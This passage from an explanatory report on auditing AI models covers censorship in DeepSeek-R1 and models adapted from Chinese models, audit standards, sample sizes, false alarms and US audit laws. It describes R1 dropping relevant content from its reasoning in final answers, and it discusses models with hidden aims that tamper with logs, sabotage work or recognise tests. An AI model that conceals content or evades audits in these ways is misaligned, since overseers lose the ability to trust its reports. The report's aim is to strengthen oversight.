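relevance = 100 × (topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the reasoning)

If the reasoning contained four of the words and the answer only one, the score was 25. The score was zero on 72 topics, about 11%, where the model's reasoning dealt with the subject but the answer contained none of the words. None of the 20 unrelated topics scored zero. Zero scores were most common on the legal system, politics and history, and especially when the topic involved criticism of the government or a call for collective action.

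An auditor who counted only refusals would have recorded 12 failures and missed another 72, which were off-topic answers. Those answers could also pass the Chinese test, because they may contain none of the 31 risks.

The researchers then gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and had it write the answers. R1's own answers left out words such as "objective", "government" and "transparency" more often than V3's did. On general topics, R1's answers also used "innovation" and "enhance" more often, two words that are common in *People's Daily*, the CCP's newspaper. This evidence is weaker because those two words are also common in business writing, and V3 is a different model that might have written differently for reasons unrelated to censorship.

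Word counts are crude too, because an answer can discuss a subject without using the counted words. Comparing the model's reasoning with its answer also can't detect anything missing from both. Qiu and colleagues suspect this happened with some historical topics, where the reasoning and answer matched closely but both may have avoided the question.

The study shows that R1 can produce relevant material and then leave it out of its final answer. A question bank that marks only final answers can't distinguish R1 from a model that never learned about the subject. The study doesn't show what R1 believes, because the researchers didn't test whether it relied on the omitted material in other tasks, the way Slocum and colleagues did with implanted claims.

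### What survives when others adapt a model

Many people use Chinese models without knowing it, because companies build their own products on them. A developer can retrain the original model or use distillation, which trains a different model on the original's answers.

Colville and colleagues tested Chinese models and adaptations of them from ten companies, and found official Chinese messaging in models from all ten. One model, built by the Japanese company Abeja on Qwen2.5, once replied in Chinese to a Japanese question about human rights in Xinjiang, saying it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. It acknowledged Japan's control of disputed islands when the question used only their Japanese name, but claimed they had always been Chinese when the question also included their Chinese name.

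NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users built on DeepSeek, gave a balanced answer in English when researchers asked about the history of Taiwan as "its own country". When they misspelled "its" as "it's", the chatbot replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. This kind of error is hard for an auditor to anticipate. The study shows that such messages can survive retraining, but it doesn't establish how often they appear, because the researchers asked each question only about three times and judged the answers by reading them.

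Retraining can reduce the effect. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two methods researchers have used on DeepSeek-R1. One retrains the model on factual answers to questions it used to refuse, and the other alters the weights most closely associated with censorship. Both reportedly reduced refusals without much loss of ability. The paper concludes that R1's censorship can be changed, but that it is not a separate layer a developer can simply remove. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen were less favourable to China, but that the original tendency sometimes reappeared.

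A model's answers can also depend on where it runs. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* found that DeepSeek's own version of R1 diverged from other models on Chinese topics, but a version on Amazon's cloud service did not. A test of one version is therefore poor evidence about another, even when both have the same name.

Evidence is mixed on whether distilled models inherit censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which models distilled from R1 inherited its censorship. In July 2026, the San Francisco company CTGT reported that a model it had distilled from DeepSeek V4 Flash did not. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes how CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of similar questions, with only one question in each pair about China. DeepSeek's model claimed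 there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the distilled model answered that the evidence showed the camps existed.

The choice of the second model may explain part of the difference. The earlier research included versions of Qwen that had learned from R1. Qwen is a Chinese model, so some of the censorship could have been there already. CTGT's experiment covered only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship did not carry over. CTGT also sells distilled models, though it says these don't use Chinese models.

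Commercial interest is a common problem in this research. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes two further studies from October, both by companies that publish modified versions of Qwen. Interpretic AI measured censorship in Qwen3.8-27B and released a version without the censorship. Hirundo reported that the security of code written by Qwen3-Coder varied with the client named in the model's instructions. By 1 November, nobody appeared to have replicated either result. Hirundo's test is worth repeating because an auditor can check code for security flaws without deciding which political answers are correct.

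An auditor needs a reason to test an adapted model for these effects. Colville and colleagues point out that the licences of many Chinese models don't require developers to credit them, and that a European company could put a renamed version of DeepSeek into public use without identifying it. They want the EU AI Act to make companies disclose which model a product is built on. Without that information, few auditors would think to ask a chatbot about medicines any questions about Taiwan. If the hospital knew that its chatbot ran on a Chinese model, it could test for refusals and slanted answers in every language its patients speak.

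## What an audit of a model's beliefs and values would need

The hospital could already test its chatbot for slanted answers and wrong doses, but an audit needs more than a list of questions. Somebody has to state what the test should establish, choose the standard for a correct answer and obtain the right access. The auditor then has to ask enough questions, settle disputes over the marking and write a report. Finally, a regulator or customer has to decide what happens if the chatbot fails.

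### A claim that the chatbot could fail

The claim "Our chatbot gives accurate advice about medicines" is too vague to audit, because the supplier could defend almost any result. A better claim specifies the version of the system, the questions, the standard for a correct answer and how many errors are acceptable. For example, the supplier might claim that version 4.2, with its current system prompt, gives the maximum dose on the US label for every drug the hospital stocks, with no more than one wrong answer in 1,000. To make this a claim about what the model believes, the supplier could add that the chatbot uses the same dose when it works out how many tablets a patient needs.

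Claims about values can be just as specific. The supplier could claim that the rate at which the chatbot recommends a symptom checker changes by less than ten percentage points when only the name of the checker's maker is changed. "The model has no hidden aims" is much harder to test, because the auditor would have to rule out aims that nobody has thought of. An auditor can check the narrower claim that the model doesn't tamper with its own logs in a given set of tasks.

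### Where the correct answers come from

Safety audits work best with a standard or a defined set of expectations, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive. An auditor of the hospital's chatbot could use four kinds:

| Reference standard | Example | Who sets the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Settled facts in a narrow field | The maximum dose of citalopram | The drug regulator |
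| Legal duties | Whether the chatbot tells patients it is a machine | Legislators and courts |
| The developer's model specification | Whether it flatters a patient who proposes a dangerous plan | The developer |
| Comparison with other models | How it describes a treatment that doctors disagree about | Nobody, so other models' answers serve as a baseline |

Drug labels are the easiest standard to defend, because a regulator has already weighed the evidence and publishes each change. But the auditor still has to choose which country's label to use. The maximum dose of citalopram drops from 40 mg to 20 mg after age 60 in the US but after 65 in Britain, so a chatbot that gives every 62-year-old the same limit will be wrong in one of the two countries.

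Some legal duties are almost as easy to check. An auditor needs only a few conversations to find out whether a chatbot identifies itself as a machine. Other duties depend on words such as "reasonable" or "fair", which courts interpret case by case. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, show how an auditor might turn past decisions into a standard. They took 1,000 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial and had an AI model record 45 yes-or-no facts about each case, on matters such as delay and legal counsel. A statistical model then estimated how much weight the court gave to each fact. They did the same for ten language models that decided the same cases, and compared each model's list of weights β with the court's:

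similarity = (β(court) · β(model)) / (‖β(court)‖ × ‖β(model)‖)

A score of 1 means the model weighs the facts in the same proportions as the court, and 0 means the two sets of weights are unrelated. The ten models scored from −0.21 to 0.84. Telling the models how the court weighed the facts improved the match for several that had scored poorly.

Weller and Barkett applied the same method to a German dataset of past consumer credit decisions. The lender had given applicants' sex and marital status about as much weight as their housing, and had also considered whether they were foreign workers. The language models relied on these attributes less than the lender had, so an auditor who marked them against the lender's record could have penalised them for discriminating less. Past decisions are a suitable standard only if they were acceptable. Even the court's weights only partly predicted its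 rulings, so a low score is a reason to read a model's decisions closely but doesn't prove that they are unlawful.

### The developer's own specification

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must tell the AI Office how they intend their most capable models to behave. Measure 7.1 of the Code requires them to describe the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse. They must also provide the system prompt. The Code doesn't specify how detailed any of this must be.

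Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that the description exists to help the AI Office judge whether a developer's safety measures suit the risks. From that purpose Chan derives four criteria for a good specification:

- It includes every intended behaviour that could significantly affect the systemic risks.
- It states each principle in enough detail to show its effect on those risks.
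- It explains how the model should resolve significant conflicts between principles and instructions.
- It contains the system prompts for all of the developer's own products that use the model.

A rule that only forbids helping people obtain nuclear weapons would fail the second criterion, because it leaves unclear whether the model may give general facts about these weapons. The third criterion covers only significant conflicts because thirty principles make 435 possible pairs, and few developers could describe how to handle every one.

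Chan also suggests ways to find what a developer has left out of its specification. A company that tests its model for flattery presumably intends it not to flatter, and one that advertises its model's ability to work alone presumably has intentions about its autonomy. If the specification omits such an intention, the AI Office can ask why. An earlier version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for instance, had no principles on autonomy.

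System prompts need a separate check, because a developer may use several. The prompt for xAI's Grok 4 chat service told the model to take a non-partisan view on certain political questions, but the prompt for software developers did not. A submitted prompt may also no longer be in use. Chan recommends comparing it with prompts that outsiders have extracted from the product, although these can be unreliable. Chan also recommends asking for records of how the company prevents unauthorised changes.

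Chan's criteria are for judging the document, but an auditor would also have to test whether the model follows it. Anthropic's constitution, for example, includes the principle that Claude "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true". An auditor could test that with questions like those in the MASK benchmark, which give a model a reason to lie.

Auditing a model against its developer's own specification avoids much of the dispute over official truth, because the developer chose the standard and has little reason to call it unfair. But a developer can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. A regulator could reduce this problem by listing the subjects every specification must address and letting the developer decide what position to take on each. A chatbot can also be honest and still give the wrong drug dose, so the auditor still needs the drug label to check its answers.

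### Comparison with other models

When people don't agree on the right answer to a question, an auditor can at least check whether a model's answer differs from its competitors' answers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (June 2026) describes two ways to do this with black-box access. Both begin by asking a suspect model and a group of baseline models the same questions.

In the first method, software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. With N questions and K models, the deviation score of model j is

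D(j) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ (1/(K − 1)) Σₖ distance(answer of j to i, answer of k to i) ]

where k runs over the other models. A statistical test then shows whether the suspect's score exceeds the baseline by more than chance would explain. In the second method, an AI judge rates each answer for evasion, refusal and slanted framing. The auditor subtracts the median rating of the other models from the suspect's rating on each question, and takes the median of those differences.

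On 100 questions about China, DeepSeek's own version of R1 had a deviation score of 0.056, compared with 0.023 for the baseline. Two AI judges rated it six and seven points above the others on a ten-point scale. It didn't differ significantly on 100 questions about American politics. Meta's chatbot stood out on 50 questions about Meta, but the open model it is built on did not. The researchers also trained a small Llama model on mixtures of R1's and Claude's answers, and its score rose as the share of R1's answers increased.

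The embedding method also gave false alarms. When the researchers treated each of the eight models in turn as the suspect, the method flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's chatbot on American politics, but neither AI judge did. The researchers therefore recommend using embeddings to find candidates and an AI judge to confirm them.

Neither method can correct for a badly chosen baseline, which is a concern here because most of the baseline models were Western. Suppose a drug's dose limit changed last month and seven of eight models still give the old one. The framework would flag the only correct model. The researchers recommend using baseline models from different developers and first testing each against the others to see whether any is already an outlier. These steps make the comparison fairer, but a large difference still shows only that a model is unusual. The auditor then has to find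 out why, and should not treat the score as a measure of accuracy.

### Access and the number of questions

To test the doses, the auditor needs only to query the chatbot, provided it is the same one that patients use. Otherwise, a supplier could submit a version prepared for the audit. The auditor can guard against this by sending some questions unannounced through the patients' own website. Brundage and colleagues also suggest statistical signatures that can confirm whether two models are the same, and test environments in which the company can't see the questions. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they would have the auditor count the refusal against it. To search for hidden aims, the auditor would need the model's weights and preferably its training data.

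The number of questions depends on the error rate in the claim. If the chatbot answers a share *p* of questions wrongly, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent questions is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model answers *n* questions without an error, the highest error rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by *n*. No errors in 300 questions therefore puts the error rate below about 1%. To support the supplier's claim of one error in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 questions without an error. At a hospital where patients ask 2,000 questions about doses each month, an error rate of 1% would mean 20 wrong answers a month, compared with two at 0.1%.

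If the model gets one of the 300 questions wrong, the upper limit on its error rate rises to about 1.6%. The auditor would need about 470 questions with only that one error to bring the limit back below 1%.

The questions also have to be independent. An auditor who asks for the doses of 30 drugs, wording each question ten ways, gets 300 answers. But if the chatbot's accuracy depends on the drug rather than the wording, the ten answers about each drug will tend to be right or wrong together. In the worst case the auditor has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit is nearly 10%.

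Even 3,000 random questions might not include citalopram. The auditor can instead ask about every drug on the hospital's list. Covering 600 drugs in five wordings, two languages and two age groups takes 12,000 questions, which software can ask in an afternoon. Random questions would still be useful for finding problems the list doesn't cover, such as errors about drugs that shouldn't be combined.

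Tests for values need large samples too, because the auditor is comparing two rates. Suppose the chatbot recommends a symptom checker in 50% of conversations when another company makes it and 60% when the model's own developer does. The auditor would need about 390 conversations with each company's name for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference of five points would take about four times as many.

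### Marking the answers

Some answers will be hard to mark. If a 68-year-old asks about citalopram and the chatbot replies "40 mg, but ask your doctor", one pharmacist might call the answer wrong and another might accept it. The auditor should write the marking rules before seeing any answers. A reasonable rule would count a missing age limit as an error if the patient has given an age, and as an omission otherwise.

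An AI model can do most of the marking, but it can make more mistakes than the chatbot. If the model wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers, a perfect chatbot will appear to make 30 errors in 3,000 questions. A pharmacist should therefore check every answer the model rejects, and a random sample of those it accepts to find errors it missed. When two pharmacists disagree, a third can decide.

The supplier should also see the rejected answers and be able to object to them. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors in an audit without influencing its conclusions. If a rejected answer was about a dose, the supplier could point to a newer label. It would have more to dispute in a claim about a value, such as whether the two versions of a question differed in only one detail.

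### False alarms and penalties

A hidden aim in a model is harder to confirm than a wrong dose of medicine, which a pharmacist can check by reading the label. If hidden aims are rare, most of the developers that a test flags may be innocent, even if the test seems accurate.

Suppose that two models in every 100 have a hidden aim. A test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average it will correctly flag 1.8 models and wrongly flag 4.9:

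0.90 × 2 = 1.8

0.05 × 98 = 4.9

The probability that a flagged model has a hidden aim is therefore 1.8 divided by 6.7, or about 27%. If regulators fined the developer of every flagged model, they would punish nearly three innocent developers for each guilty one.

This result depends heavily on how common hidden aims are. If 20 in 100 models had a hidden aim, about 82% of the flagged models would have one, but if only one in 1,000 did, fewer than 2% of the flagged models would. Nobody knows the true figure. The assumed 90% detection rate is also generous, since the best methods in recent trials with planted behaviours did much worse.

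A second test would help if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. If it were equally accurate, about 1.6 guilty models and 0.2 innocent ones would fail both tests, so a model that failed both would be guilty about 87% of the time. But if both tests react to the same harmless oddity, such as an unusual writing style, the second adds little.

A single flag should therefore lead to a closer investigation, not a fine. If the suspected aim could cause serious harm, a regulator might also delay the model's release for a few weeks while auditors examine its weights, training data and logs. Before penalizing the developer, the regulator should have evidence that another expert can reproduce, such as records of the model sabotaging its work. The regulator could still fine a developer that hides a flag or refuses to investigate it. Fining developers for the flag itself would give them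 another reason not to look for faults, as in Coglianese and Lazer's model of firms that avoid planning.

Wrong doses need a different approach because the answer itself is the fault. Once a pharmacist has confirmed that the chatbot tells patients to take 60 mg, the regulator doesn't need to know why. It could give the supplier two days to correct the answer before imposing a fine.

### How much confidence an audit supports

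Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence, so readers need to know how thorough each one was. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of the most advanced developers. The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
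| 2. Moderate | Months or longer; some internal data, test logs and staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years; weights, training data and all relevant staff and records | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
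| 4. Very high | Continuous; also hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level as a minimum for advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the first already achievable and expected the second by the middle of the year if companies invested in it. They thought the third and fourth might be possible in 2027, but were unsure.

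The levels mainly describe how far an auditor has to trust the company, but a model could deceive even an honest developer. A fourth-level audit might establish that the company concealed nothing and still miss a hidden aim that the company didn't know about. At the higher levels, the auditor also studies the model's internal activity, but with the same imperfect techniques as everyone else. The hospital's dose audit, by contrast, needs little more than first-level access, and should cost far less than the table suggests because it tests one narrow claim.

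### Evidence from inside the model

An auditor with access to a model's internal activity has to present that evidence so that readers can check it. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, July 2026) tested one way to do this. Each piece of internal evidence comes with its source and a caveat, and the audit report may cite it only to support a particular finding.

Yoo had an AI model write 600 reports on 60 passages from laws and other documents about AI. The model wrote several reports on each passage, with the same instructions but different evidence. For some reports it had notes on the passage, for others it had readings of a second model's internal activity as that model processed the passage, and for others it had both. For a control group, it had internal readings from a different passage. Reviewers scored 240 of the reports on a scale from 1 to 5.

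Reports with only internal readings cited about ten pieces of evidence, while those with only notes cited about four. But the claims in the reports with internal readings were less well supported by the passage (3.25 against 4.52), and reviewers found those reports less useful. Reports with both kinds of evidence scored highest on usefulness, at 4.92, but misused evidence more than those with only notes.

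The control group's results are the most worrying. Its reports cited nearly as much evidence as the others, even though all the internal readings were irrelevant. In 39 of 60 cases, the report was largely right about the passage but misused the evidence badly, and only three of those reports included a warning that the evidence was weak. A regulator who read one of the 39 would probably have found it convincing.

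The experiment used small models, and larger ones may be better at recognising irrelevant evidence. But these reports could be right because the answer was in the passage. An auditor looking for a hidden aim has no such passage, so irrelevant evidence could lead to a wrong conclusion. Auditors could adapt Yoo's control by secretly replacing the internal evidence with readings from another model. If the draft report's conclusion stays the same, it doesn't depend on the evidence the report cites.

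### Licensed private regulators

Few government agencies could do this work themselves. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The government would set the outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and the private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to achieve them. Unlike an ordinary auditor, a private regulator could impose requirements and collect fines. It could lose its licence if its clients missed the government's targets.

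Private regulation suits hospital chatbots well. There are many suppliers, drug labels provide a clear standard for judging answers, and a health agency could check each private regulator by putting a few hundred questions to the chatbots that regulator had approved. The agency would have to supervise perhaps five or ten regulators rather than every supplier.

A market of competing private regulators suits the most advanced models less well. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition may fail if only two or three companies make a particular kind of AI. They also warn that private regulators might help their clients cheat, and that governments might neglect to supervise the regulators. They cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the weak oversight of Boeing before two of its 737 MAXs crashed. Hadfield was an adviser to OpenAI when the paper appeared, and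 Clark is a founder of Anthropic, so both had ties to companies the scheme would cover.

A government can withdraw a private regulator's licence for poor results only if it can measure those results. It can count accidents or wrong doses, but it has no independent count of models with hidden aims, so a lenient regulator could keep its licence for years. The government would also still set the outcomes, so the scheme doesn't answer the objection to officials judging contested questions.

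### What new American laws would audit

California has adopted part of the idea in a law called SB 813. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a statement from the sponsor's office, describes a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state will designate independent verification organisations with expertise in assessing AI risks, and has until 2028 to write the criteria. These organisations may accept payment from the companies they assess, but the terms cannot depend on the result.

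An earlier version of California's SB 813, quoted in an analysis for the State Assembly, defined an audit as a check of whether an AI model or system complied with state law, or an assessment against an advanced safety standard. The software industry group BSA welcomed amendments in August that removed the plan for the state to develop such standards. The version that passed, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. An auditor could make that assessment without asking a model any questions. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law will be relevant but not conclusive, which gives companies less protection than the defence available in Texas.

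From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers of advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor will check the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the law, which mainly requires a published safety framework and reports on models and incidents. The audit report must explain each failure to comply and recommend improvements, and the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine can be at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

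The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill from July, would create federal licences for verification organisations to assess the largest developers' safety frameworks, governance, monitoring and measures against catastrophic risk. It would make auditors answerable for results as well as paperwork, because an organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the bill treats a risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, and competent auditors could easily disagree about whether they do.

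None of the three would require a test of what a model believes. Legislators could add such a test for narrow factual claims without changing much else, since the rules on independence, publication and licences would work equally well for it.

### When a result expires

A model can change the day after an audit. Brundage and colleagues would time each check according to how quickly its subject changes. An auditor might review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine a new model or a serious incident when it occurs, and use software to monitor the product's behaviour continuously. A certificate would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changes.

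For the hospital's chatbot, those conditions would include the model version, the system prompt, the search tool and the drug labels. The supplier controls the first three and should repeat the test before changing any of them. Drug labels can change without the supplier doing anything, as citalopram's did in 2011. The auditor could subscribe to notices of label changes and retest the chatbot on the affected drug the same day.

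A yearly audit, as in Illinois, would cover only one version in 12 if a supplier updated its model every month. The *FRONTIER Act* would also call for a new risk assessment after a "substantial modification", such as a new feature or the release of a model's weights, but it leaves officials to define the term more precisely. That will be difficult because a small change to a prompt can alter many answers.

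Frequent testing increases the number of false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 5% of sound models and its runs are independent, it has a 46% chance of flagging an unchanged, sound model at least once in a year of monthly runs. A person should therefore review the evidence behind an automated flag before anyone withdraws a certificate.

### What auditors could do now

The hospital doesn't have to wait for a new law. It could write the dose audit into its contract, require the supplier to pass before patients use the chatbot, and repeat the test after every update. The labels are public, asking the questions costs little, and pharmacists already know how to mark the answers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments put audit requirements into their own purchasing rules, especially for health and defence.

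Auditors could also begin testing models against their developers' specifications, and testing for bias by changing one detail at a time. The main obstacles are that specifications differ in what they cover, some system prompts remain private, and no regulator has decided how large a bias is acceptable. Auditors can still report the size of a bias without an agreed limit, much as New York's hiring audits report impact ratios without a pass mark.

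An auditor can already establish that a model holds a particular false belief, but cannot list everything it believes. The auditor has to choose which subjects to test, so an error that nobody suspects may go undetected through many audits.

No auditor can yet certify that a model is free of hidden aims. Researchers would first need to know how often their methods find aims that arose naturally, and how to test a model that may recognise the test. Until then, an auditor can report which aims it looked for, what access it had, and how often its methods found similar aims that researchers had planted. If a regulator required auditors to certify that a model had no hidden aims, they would probably do so, but the regulator would have little reason to believe them.
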